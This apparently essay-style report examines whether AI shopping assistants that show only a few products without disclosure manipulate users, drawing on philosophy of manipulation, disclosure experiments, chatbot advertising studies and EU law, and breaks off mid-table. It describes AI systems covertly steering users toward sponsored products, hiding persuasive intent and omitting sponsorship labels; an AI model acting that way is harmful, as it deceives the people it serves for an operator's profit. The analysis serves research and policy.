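The request for reels "in USA" succeeded, which fits a blocked phrase best. But it doesn't rule out an instruction, because "in USA" can also mean that a product is available in the United States. Any shopper could test this further by trying "American-made", "manufactured in America" and "made in Germany". Only Amazon can easily run the test in the last column.

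Even a complete set of answers would not reveal Amazon's motive, because a rule meant to avoid repeating false labels could block exactly the same requests as one meant to protect Chinese sellers.

The flight experiment gives much better evidence about the effect of instructions, because the researchers wrote the system prompt and chose the sponsored airlines at random. All the models received the same suggestion, so the gap between Grok's 83% and Claude's 28% must come from differences between the models, though the experiment can't show which part of their training was responsible.

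The web-page studies are the most relevant to training data, since their prompts didn't ask for deceptive designs and models learn from existing websites, many of which use such designs. But a request to sell more is also an instruction, and *Deception at Scale* found that prompts emphasizing business interests produced more dark patterns. Comparing pages made with and without such a goal can separate its effect from the model's default behavior. The comparison cannot show whether that behavior came from the websites in the training data or from later training in which people rated the model's pages.

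Operators could also steer a model without a written instruction. Wu and colleagues mention that they could reward certain recommendations during training or adjust the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. Even the full system prompt would not reveal either method.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) uses the term "Probability Placement" for commercial influence on what a model is likely to recommend and how it describes it. Conventional advertising labels require a distinct advertisement, but this influence is spread through the assistant's ordinary wording. Auditors could still detect the effect by swapping brand names between products. They would need the operator's training records and commercial contracts to find out whether it had paid for, requested or merely inherited the preference.

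## When does leaving options out become manipulation?

A retailer that wants to sell its own kettles can stop stocking other brands, or stock them but leave them off the page. An early and influential definition of manipulation covers both. In their 1986 work on informed consent, quoted in *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare* (Osamor and Grady, 2018), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define manipulation as any intentional and successful influence that changes someone's "actual choices" without coercion, or changes how they perceive those choices without persuasion.

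Leaving rival kettles off an AI-generated shopping page usually manipulates only the shopper's information, because a shopper who knows a kettle's name can still search for it. Removing those kettles from the warehouse would manipulate the shopper's options. The difference shrinks as people come to depend on one interface. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a search engine that hides results for its own purposes may exert "coercive power" over a user who relies on it. The paper describes coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, so the term fits an agent that offers a single kettle better than it fits a page that shows four.

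Faden and Beauchamp's definition of manipulation is very broad. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that it counts a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture as a manipulator. It also seems to cover any shop that deliberately shows a short list. Blumenthal-Barby treats omitting information or options as its own category and leaves open whether a particular omission is wrong. She also criticizes the idea that an influence threatens autonomy only if it is hard to resist. Someone who conceals an option exerts no pressure, and the problem is that the other person doesn't know there is anything to resist.

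The philosopher Joseph Raz gave another reason to care about options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argued that personal autonomy has three conditions. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists them as suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which roughly means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

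A shopping page that shows only four kettles, without disclosing that it left others out, mainly threatens the shopper's independence, because someone else has settled part of the choice without the shopper knowing. The range is still adequate, since four kettles are enough for almost anyone who needs one. An assistant that left out most of the treatments open to a patient, or most of the careers open to a student, could make the range itself inadequate.

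Raz also wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but distorts how the person decides. Philosophers disagree about this, and Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes a case that shows why. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal, and a police officer believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but hospital rules force her to admit him. He has manipulated the officer's beliefs and the psychiatrist's situation, but some philosophers call only his deception of the officer "manipulation". A page that hides kettles does some of both, because it changes what the shopper sees and can also leave them with a false belief about what is for sale.

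Whether leaving options out counts as manipulation may matter less than this debate suggests. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch lists narrowing someone's options as a standard way to compromise their autonomy, separate from coercion, deception and manipulation. In his example, an employer keeps a worker by making sure no other job is available. The worker's decision to stay is then less autonomous, whatever we call the employer's conduct.

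Operators can fairly reply that every page has to omit some kettles, but that doesn't justify choosing them by how little they earn the operator. Defenders of nudges make the same argument about cafeterias, where some dish has to be at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door to make the rival late for an interview, and the crowding doesn't excuse him.

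### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In a companion article, they call an influence hidden if people are unaware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. This view remains common in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see.

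Undisclosed narrowing fits the first half of Susser and colleagues' definition well, because the influence is hidden: shoppers can't see that a kettle has been left out. It fits the second half, which requires the influence to exploit a weakness, less well. An omission affects even perfectly rational shoppers, because nobody can choose a kettle they have never heard of. The definition still applies if ignorance of the market, or trust in the assistant, counts as a weakness.

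Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. Someone being guilt-tripped often knows exactly what is happening. Unnoticed influence isn't always manipulation either, since a nurse who assists in an operation influences the patient without the patient's awareness but doesn't manipulate them.

Klenk also explains why the hidden-influence view is attractive despite these examples. An influence that people see and willingly go along with is hard to fault, and one that they see but go along with unwillingly looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden distinguishes it from both persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues draw the line this way, but their version would count every guilt trip that someone resents as coercion, which seems too strong.

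The guilt trip is a weak objection to applying the hidden-influence view to undisclosed narrowing, because such narrowing is hidden by definition. The view has a bigger difficulty here, since Susser and colleagues count manipulation as successful only if the target is unaware of it. The same kettle page could therefore manipulate a first-time visitor but not a former advertising executive who assumes that companies pay to appear on every list.

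### Manipulation as trickery

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. On this view, an assistant manipulates a shopper if it tries to create the false belief that the four kettles on the page are the best ones available.

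The account doesn't easily cover someone who never wonders how the list was made. A shopper in a hurry may believe only that the page shows four kettles, which is true. One reply is that the page still misdirects the shopper's attention to four kettles that matter less to the choice than one that was left out. This reply works only if some missing kettle was more relevant.

Philosophers who favour the trickery view also disagree about whose standards count. Some say manipulators must themselves regard the belief as false or the reason as bad. Others say it must actually be false or bad. A retailer that sincerely but wrongly considers its own kettles the best could be a manipulator on the second version but not on the first.

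The best-known objection to the trickery account is that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative but don't trick anyone. In 2025 Noggle responded with the Mistake Account, his view that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this view, trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure produces a choice that goes against the person's better judgement. According to the encyclopedia, it is not yet clear whether other philosophers will accept that pressure works this way. Leaving a kettle out of the options shown puts no pressure on anyone, so the older trickery account is enough for most cases of narrowing.

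### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. In a later version, as summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators disregard whether their method shows people reasons to do what the manipulator wants. Suppose an operator tests hundreds of layouts and keeps the one that sells the most kettles. If it never considers whether that layout helps people see which kettle suits them, its influence is careless, even if it hides nothing.

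This makes it easier to apply the idea of manipulation to software, but it risks labelling ordinary carelessness as manipulation. A small shop that installs a ready-made assistant and never tests it has been negligent, but calling it "manipulative" suggests that it was trying to get its way. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, offers a partial answer in her view that a manipulator must aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A shop that wants to sell kettles has such an aim, so the question becomes how much checking we can reasonably expect from it, which neither account quantifies.

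Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, doubts in a 2025 work that any precise definition can capture what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, and argues that an approximate definition is good enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. He also discusses "sludge", the practice of deliberately making something harder than necessary to discourage people from doing it. Hiding a cheap kettle so that only a determined shopper can find it would be an obvious candidate.

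An approximate definition helps little in borderline cases, which are common when a list has several purposes. Sunstein could reply that lawmakers need to identify only the clear cases. Philosophers have made similar points about ethics. Anne Barnhill, for example, suggests identifying the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative, then asking whether that feature is a problem. For the kettle page, this means asking who chose the criterion, who benefits from it and what the shopper believes about it.

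### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues reviewed these debates to find out what "manipulation" could mean for an AI system whose designers never wanted it to manipulate anyone. They found that definitions vary along four dimensions.

The system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. A system trained to maximize commission might have this one:

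kettles shown → shopper's beliefs about what is available → purchase → commission

The system's reward depends on what the shopper believes, so the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs. If the reward instead came from an independent check of whether the list matched the shopper's request, that incentive would disappear.

A system with an incentive to manipulate may not act on it, because training may have been too short or the data too limited. A system can also behave manipulatively without such an incentive, for instance by imitating sales talk in its training data. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole training process as well as the formal objective. They add that systems have more opportunities to manipulate when they optimize over longer periods. For example, an assistant rewarded for a customer's purchases over a year could gain from gradually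 leading the customer to believe that only a few brands exist.

Intent distinguishes a pattern that serves a goal from one that arises by accident. Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation, but they find it hard to say what people have to be unaware of. A shopper may know that an AI system chose which kettles to show, but not how the company trained the system or what the company earns from each sale.

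Harm is hard to assess because it requires a comparison. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. For a recommendation system, "without it" could mean a random list, a competitor's list or no platform at all. Choosing between these is the same problem as choosing a reference set, and an auditor who has already chosen one for measuring coverage can use it here too. The auditor still has to decide what makes a shopper better off, which Carroll and colleagues stress is a value judgement.

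To avoid that judgement, some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program ordering maths exercises to help students learn more would then count as manipulative. Influencing students is the purpose of the program, and students can meaningfully agree to it.

### Can a model intend to leave something out?

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether the system is conscious. They also describe several ways to make this definition more precise.

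Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose that a system intends an action it performs if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, according to its own goals and model of the world. Hal Ashton's definition requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. To apply either definition to a missing kettle, we would need to know what the model expected the omission to achieve. We usually can't find this out, because a language model has no readable list of goals and expectations.

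A third approach is to test behaviour. Zachary Kenton and colleagues describe an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A tester could apply this by moving the commission from one kettle to another and seeing whether the list changes to match. If it does, the selection depends on the commission rather than always favouring certain brands.

The flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues came close to this test, and most models seemed to be following the operator's suggestion more than trying to earn the operator a commission. In such cases, we can reasonably consider the operator's intent in place of the model's. A company that writes "prioritize these airlines" intends its customers to see those airlines first, just as it would if it were instructing a human employee.

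The substitution fails when nobody wrote an instruction. A shop may rent a model from a developer that has never heard of the shop, and the model may favour famous brands because they appeared so often in its training data. Neither company intended to hide the small kettle maker. The encyclopedia discusses an intermediate case, in which an algorithm tries many versions of an interface and keeps those that increase purchases. The algorithm could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

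Philosophers have proposed several ways to describe such a system. Some say that manipulation never requires intent, others that the system lacks intent and so does not manipulate. A third view is that it manipulates in a looser sense, and a fourth traces the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The fourth view has the practical advantage of holding a person or company responsible. Carroll and colleagues similarly insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't excuse its designers.

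An accidental omission can become intentional. Suppose an operator learns from an audit that its assistant never shows a rival's cheaper kettle, and finds that fixing this would reduce its profits. If it leaves the assistant alone for that reason, the operator has now chosen the omission, even though nobody has changed the code.

### Four versions of the kettle page

Suppose a shopper asks an online marketplace for a quiet kettle under $50. The ordinary results page would show 20 kettles. The AI-generated page shows four under the heading "Kettles for you" and doesn't explain how it chose them. The table shows whether the page likely manipulates the shopper under each account. These verdicts are applications of the accounts to a case the philosophers did not discuss.

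| How the system chose the four kettles | Hidden influence | Trickery | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the shopper's stated criteria | No | No | No |
| By a bias towards popular brands that nobody intended | No, if manipulation requires intent | No, because nobody is trying to mislead | Yes, if the operator should have checked |
| By undisclosed commission, which pushes out the best kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
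| By undisclosed commission, but with the best kettle still shown | Yes | Depends on what the shopper comes to believe | Depends on why the best kettle is there |

The accounts agree when the system follows the shopper's criteria. The page leaves out the other 16 kettles without mentioning them, so this is still undisclosed narrowing. But the shopper asked for the selection, would expect it, and correctly believes that these kettles suit the request. Faden and Beauchamp's broader definition might still count the page as manipulation, because the operator deliberately changed what the shopper perceives without offering an argument. That is a good reason to prefer a narrower definition.

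Real requests seldom narrow the options so neatly. If ten kettles are quiet and cost less than $50, but the page shows only four, the system needs another way to choose among them. A marketplace that chooses by commission could truthfully say that every kettle on the page meets the request, but choosing this way moves the page from the first row of the table towards the last.

The disagreement over popularity bias is about intent. The shopper may lose as much as under the commission scheme and know as little about it. Carroll and colleagues report a definition by Susser and colleagues that requires the influence to be intentional, and Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt. Klenk's account depends instead on whether the operator cared if the list showed shoppers good reasons to buy. By late 2026, published audits had found that AI systems mention popular brands more often, so an operator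 that never checks for this bias has a weaker excuse than it would have had a few years earlier.

If the operator leaves out the best kettle because of commission, that counts as manipulation under all three accounts. The shopper doesn't know what drove the choice, the heading "Kettles for you" encourages a false belief, and the operator has put its income ahead of the shopper's reasons. This is also the version that Sunstein's proposed right would most plausibly cover.

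The last version is harder to judge. The shopper loses nothing if we measure loss by the value of the best kettle on the page. It is still manipulation on the hidden-influence view if the other three kettles are there to draw the shopper towards a more profitable purchase. On the trickery view, the answer depends on what the shopper believes. A shopper who thinks the best kettle is on the page is right, but one who also thinks the marketplace picked all four for them is mistaken, and may trust a worse kettle as a result. On Klenk's view, the marketplace has shown some care if it made sure to include the best kettle, but not if it included it by luck.

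A shopper can reason sensibly from such a page and still end up where the operator wanted. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that people often follow good rules of thumb when nudged, but that a designer can use those same rules to guide them towards the designer's own ends. For example, "pick the middle price" is a decent rule for a fair list, but a poor one if the operator chose the list so that the middle price earns the highest commission.

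The four versions also show that manipulation differs from loss. Popularity bias can make a shopper miss out on a better kettle without anyone manipulating them. A shopper can also be manipulated through a commission scheme even if they would have bought the same kettle anyway.

Even if an interface is clearly manipulative, its operator may not have acted wrongly. Many philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but that good reasons can outweigh the wrong or remove it. For example, someone trying to stop gambling might be glad that an assistant quietly leaves out casinos. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. To apply her view to the commission page, we would ask whether the marketplace owed the shopper impartial advice.

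### What an audit can establish

The first and last versions of the page could look the same. If the four quietest cheap kettles also earned the highest commission, a screenshot couldn't show which criterion the system had used. An auditor can test this by asking for a large kettle instead. If the same four appear, the system is probably not following the stated criteria.

An outside auditor can see that kettles are missing, whether the page says so, and roughly how well the list matches the request. Finding out what users believe requires a survey, such as the one Dash and colleagues used to learn what people thought Alexa meant by "a top result". Carroll and colleagues warn that such surveys can mislead, since people may be wrong about how a system works and tend to say yes when asked whether it influenced them. Researchers could avoid part of this problem with an experiment in which they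 show shoppers the full list after they have chosen and count how many want to switch. Switching would be some evidence that the short list led shoppers into a mistake.

The operator's reasons are much harder to establish. Commission rates are in contracts, incentives in training records, and intentions may appear only in internal messages. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to give researchers access, since evidence of manipulation would damage their reputations.

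Carelessness is partly an exception. Outsiders can't see which tests an operator ran before launch, but they can report a problem and see what happens. If an operator receives good evidence that its assistant always omits a rival's kettle, and the kettle is still missing a year later without explanation, that suggests indifference. But the operator may have a legitimate reason that it keeps private, such as a safety complaint about the kettle.

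An auditor can therefore often prove undisclosed narrowing but can seldom prove manipulation without the operator's records. Reporting the two separately avoids claiming more than the evidence supports. Legal definitions use different distinctions, and some don't require proof of intent.

### Would users object if they knew?

We can avoid the problem of intent by asking users what they would think of the list if they knew how the operator had made it. Blumenthal-Barby includes a similar question in her test of whether an influence respects autonomy. She also asks whether the influence significantly blocks or burdens the person's options, and whether the person is aware of it. Most shoppers would presumably accept a list based on their own criteria but object to one based on secret commissions.

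Whether people object to how a choice was presented depends on how the process is described to them. In Blumenthal-Barby's example, a surgeon tells a patient the chance of surviving an operation instead of the chance of dying. The patient may object if told that the surgeon chose these words to make consent more likely, but approve if told that the surgeon wanted to avoid needless fear and thought the operation fitted the patient's values. Both descriptions could be true. Similarly, a marketplace could say it "favoured sellers who help to keep this service free", while a critic could say it "hid cheaper kettles to earn more".

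Auditors can reduce this problem by giving every respondent the same plain facts, such as the criterion, who benefited from it and which kettles it removed. They can't eliminate it, because they still have to decide which facts to include.

Shoppers also differ. Some don't mind commission, and others would object to any personalization. Blumenthal-Barby accepts that a public policy may have to go by what most people would endorse, even though autonomy belongs to individuals. An AI-adapted interface could do better, because the company can ask each user and build the page accordingly. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for social media, where a company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its site next month and take the answers into account. They add that companies have a conflict of interest when following such wishes would cost them money.

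Whether people object to a practice also depends on what they expect. Blumenthal-Barby thinks that most people would not object to a shopkeeper arranging a display to draw attention to expensive goods, because they expect shopkeepers to do this. They expect something different from a doctor. An AI shopping assistant resembles both, since it works for the shop but talks like an adviser. If users came to expect hidden commissions everywhere, they might stop objecting to them, and the practice would pass the test only because it had become common.

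Approval may also come too late to matter. Enoch separates two parts of autonomy: living in line with one's deepest commitments, and having the final say, which he calls sovereignty. In his example, a man on a diet gives in to a dessert, and his son takes it away. The son helps the man live by his commitments but denies him the final say.

An assistant that silently removes sugary snacks from a dieter's grocery list does the same. The dieter may be grateful on finding out, so the assistant passes the test, but the dieter had no say in the filter while it was secret. If the dieter had switched on the filter in advance, they would have had the same help and kept the final say.

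## Does telling users solve the problem?

Suppose again that a retailer's ordinary results page lists 20 kettles, but its AI-generated page shows only 4 of them, including 2 of the retailer's own brand. The retailer could tell shoppers that it left some kettles out, how it chose the 4, who gains from the choice, or how to see the rest.

| What the retailer discloses | Example on the kettle page | What the shopper still doesn't know |
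|---|---|---|
| That options are missing | "Showing 4 of 20 kettles" | Why the page shows these four |
| The criterion | "Chosen by price, reviews and our profit" | Which kettles the criterion removed |
| Who gains | "We make two of these kettles" | Whether a better kettle is missing |
| How to see the rest | A "Show all 20" button | Why these four came first |

Only the button makes the other 16 kettles available. The other disclosures describe the list and leave the shopper to work out what to do about it.

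A disclosure also has to be specific to be useful. A shopper who reads OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT may not show every product still can't tell whether a particular answer left out one kettle or 200.

### Defaults that people know about

Most research on disclosing an influence concerns defaults. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that defaults "typically work best in the dark", which implies that disclosing them would weaken their effect.

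Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested disclosure with a hypothetical advance directive, a form in which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers. The form already had answers ticked for five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Each participant randomly received a version favouring either comfort or prolonging life. The researchers told some participants about the ticked answers in advance and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

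| Situation | Chose comfort when the first form favoured comfort | Chose comfort when the first form favoured prolonging life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, without a warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, after learning about the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning removed roughly two-fifths of the gap. It also disclosed that other participants had received the opposite default, so people had little reason to take the ticked answers as a recommendation. A label such as "Kettles for you" does suggest a recommendation, so a warning might reduce the effect of a real page even less. However, nobody's medical care depended on these answers. The defaults also had no detectable effect on people's overall goal for their care, which was comfort for more than three-quarters of them.

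In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much of it they would contribute to a climate protection fund. Students who saw no default gave €1.67 on average, and those who saw a preselected contribution of €8 gave €3.24.

Students contributed an average of €2.92 when told that the default was meant to encourage higher contributions, €2.49 when told only that it might influence their decision, and €2.85 when told both. The differences between the four groups with a default could be due to chance, but each group had only about 40 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. Students told only about the possible influence did not give clearly more than those with no default.

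Later research supports the view that defaults still influence people after disclosure. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). This difference disappeared in several checks, including one limited to experiments that had a group without a nudge. Some disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which may have inflated the average difference.

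*Transparency effects on policy compliance* suggests that disclosure might strengthen a default because people may feel deceived when nobody tells them about it. But the evidence is narrow, since about 88% of the effects that Bruns and Fillon's team pooled concerned defaults, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or online experiment. *Transparency and nudging*, a separate review, also finds that nudges generally keep their effect when disclosed, but warns that problems with the experiments limit what we can conclude.

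### Legitimate influence or failed protection?

These results can be read optimistically or pessimistically. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues take the optimistic view that defaults may not depend on deceit, so a government or company can use them openly. Under the hidden-influence account of manipulation, an influence that people know about does not count as manipulation.

On a pessimistic reading, disclosure does not protect people. If an operator picks a default because it is profitable, and a warning removes less than half of the default's effect, most of the harm remains.

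Both readings fit the data because disclosure can give people a fair chance to resist an influence even if few of them do. A fair chance may be enough when an employer preselects a retirement plan that suits most employees, but it is much less reassuring when a shop preselects an overpriced warranty.

The advance-directive experiment somewhat supports the pessimistic reading. The researchers assigned the defaults at random, so the ticked answers were unrelated to what each person needed, yet they still influenced people who knew about them. A defender of defaults could reply that many people have no settled view about feeding tubes, so there was no "true" choice to distort. This reply is weaker for kettles, since most shoppers know they would rather pay less for the same product.

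Neither experiment hid any options, so someone who read the warning about a preselected answer could immediately choose another. A shopper who reads "Showing 4 of 20 kettles" still has to search for the other 16 before choosing one of them. A notice alone may therefore help even less with narrowing than with defaults.

### When the adviser has something to gain

Disclosing who gains from advice can also change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when the conflict was disclosed. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, some of the 147 students guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The other students examined the jars closely and advised the guessers. Guessers earned more when their guesses were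 accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when the guesses were high.

| Average result | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the adviser suggested | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
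| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but guessers discounted them by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure. Guessers' errors grew, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, though the drop in earnings was not quite statistically significant.

Participants tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which averaged $18.16, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. A second experiment, with 261 people and house prices, largely avoided this problem. Advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that guessers again earned less with disclosure.

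The researchers propose two explanations. Advisers may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

Sah repeated the house-price experiment and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. The replication alone showed little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, but combining it with the original study showed that disclosure left them financially worse off.

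Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or when clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonest advice unrealistically easy to identify. In one of them, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. Dishonest advice from a shopping assistant is seldom so easy to identify, because a retailer can nearly always find some reason to recommend its own product.

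Disclosure can make people more likely to follow advice they trust less. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man offered ferry passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he also disclosed that he would receive a bonus if they chose it, the figure rose to 42%. Passengers felt uncomfortable about costing him his bonus or implying that he was biased.

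Shoppers probably feel less awkward saying no to software than to a person in front of them, so this pressure may be weaker with an AI assistant. The assistant could still exaggerate, because an operator that loses sales after adding a disclosure can adjust it to promote the same products harder. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments involved AI.

People can also take a disclosure as a sign of expertise. In another experiment that Sah describes, about 450 men watched a video of an actor playing a surgeon who explained two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 74% chose it, compared with 65% when he didn't, because the admission made him seem more expert. "We make two of these kettles" could have a similar effect on a shopper who takes it to mean that the retailer knows about kettles.

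### Labels in conversations with chatbots

Google brought ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. An ad label can show users that someone paid for a product to appear, but not which product it displaced or how ChatGPT chose its unlabelled product results.

In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that put ads in its replies. They gave 179 people everyday tasks, such as planning a weekend trip, without telling them in advance about the ads. Some participants used a version with no ads, some a version with unlabelled ads, and some a version with ads and a disclosure. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

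Only 51.7% of participants noticed the advertising disclosure. Participants rated the advertised products most favourably when GPT-4o promoted them without a disclosure. This suggests that disclosure may have made some users more sceptical, although each group had only about 30 people.

A larger experiment found little benefit from labels. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

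People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted those books, compared with 22.4% when they used the search engine. We would expect 20% if sponsorship had no effect. Adding "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Most people did not notice that the chatbot was steering them, and fewer than 10% detected it when the researchers told the model to hide its intent. The gap between search and chat is large, though people might choose more carefully when spending their own money.

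Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may work better than labelling a product. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot discussing public policy persuaded people less when they learned beforehand that it intended to persuade them. 79.1% remembered this disclosure afterwards.

In the same experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no label reported seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI. Some people who say they noticed an ad label may likewise be guessing, which is a reason to be careful with surveys about labels.

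However, telling users how the chatbot behaves does not always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about a personal dispute, and the chatbot was instructed to treat their actions as justified. Banners warning about this tendency changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. People may find an argument easier to resist than agreement. A shopping assistant can offer both, for example by praising the shopper's taste before recommending an expensive kettle.

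Better design could at least make labels easier to see. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), researchers placed ads in 258 chatbot conversations in four ways, with and without labels. Annotators compared the placements and judged, among other things, which ad was easier to notice. But these ratings don't measure whether seeing a label changes what people choose.

Operators also need to make sure the label appears. In the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models often did not mention that a flight was sponsored when they wrote the reply themselves. A label that ordinary software adds to the page would be more reliable than an instruction asking the model to disclose the sponsorship.

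### A way back to the full list

A "Show all 20" button lets shoppers act on a disclosure. Few good figures exist on how often people use such controls, but evidence from related settings suggests that many would ignore the button. The four kettles are in effect a default, and most people stay with defaults. In most searches that Farronato and colleagues recorded, Amazon shoppers never went past the first page, although some had presumably found what they wanted.

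People may be more willing to make a request in the chat than to click on a disclosure. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, only two people clicked on the disclosure, but many more asked the chatbot to change the advertising. One wrote, "Remove the portion about Nike, please." An assistant could therefore let shoppers type "show me what you left out", as long as the answer came from a record of the options it had considered. A model's own account would be less reliable, and one participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

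The most effective request of this kind in *Just Ask for a Table* cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open models. An operator could offer such a request as a button so that shoppers wouldn't have to suspect a problem first. However, the button would need access to the full list.

Timing matters too. In an experiment that Sah describes, 88% of people followed an adviser who had disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 50% did when they could revise their choice after the adviser had left. In the advance-directive experiment, by contrast, a gap of 11 points remained on the second form, which had nothing ticked. This is probably because social pressure ends when the adviser leaves, while an earlier answer can still influence the next one. A "Show all" button on the order confirmation page would probably come too late for many shoppers.

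Showing the alternatives alongside the recommendation may work better than disclosure alone. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report that people who received advice only from an adviser with a conflict of interest took it almost at face value, even after the conflict was disclosed. People gave that advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if they received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

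On the kettle page, the closest equivalent would be a list from an independent comparison site next to the retailer's four. The retailer's ordinary results would be a weaker check, because the same company ranks them. Either list would also make the page longer, which is a drawback for people who asked an assistant to save them from scrolling. A compact version could show only the cheapest and the best-rated kettle that the assistant left out. An agent that buys on the user's behalf could show the same two alternatives before it pays.

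## What does the law forbid, and can it be enforced?

Consumer law forbids misleading customers, and newer EU laws also restrict manipulation and deceptive interface design. A shop generally doesn't have to show every kettle it sells, but if it leaves some out without saying so, it faces the most legal risk when something else on the page suggests that the list is complete or impartial.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

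The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. A system breaks this rule only if it meets all the conditions in the table. The table applies them to two invented cases. In the first, a marketplace chooses which kettles to show based on commissions it doesn't disclose. In the second, an assistant answers people in financial trouble by naming only the lenders that pay it.

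| Condition | Kettle page | Debt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, and more likely under the heading "The best kettles for you" | Likely, if the assistant claims to be impartial |
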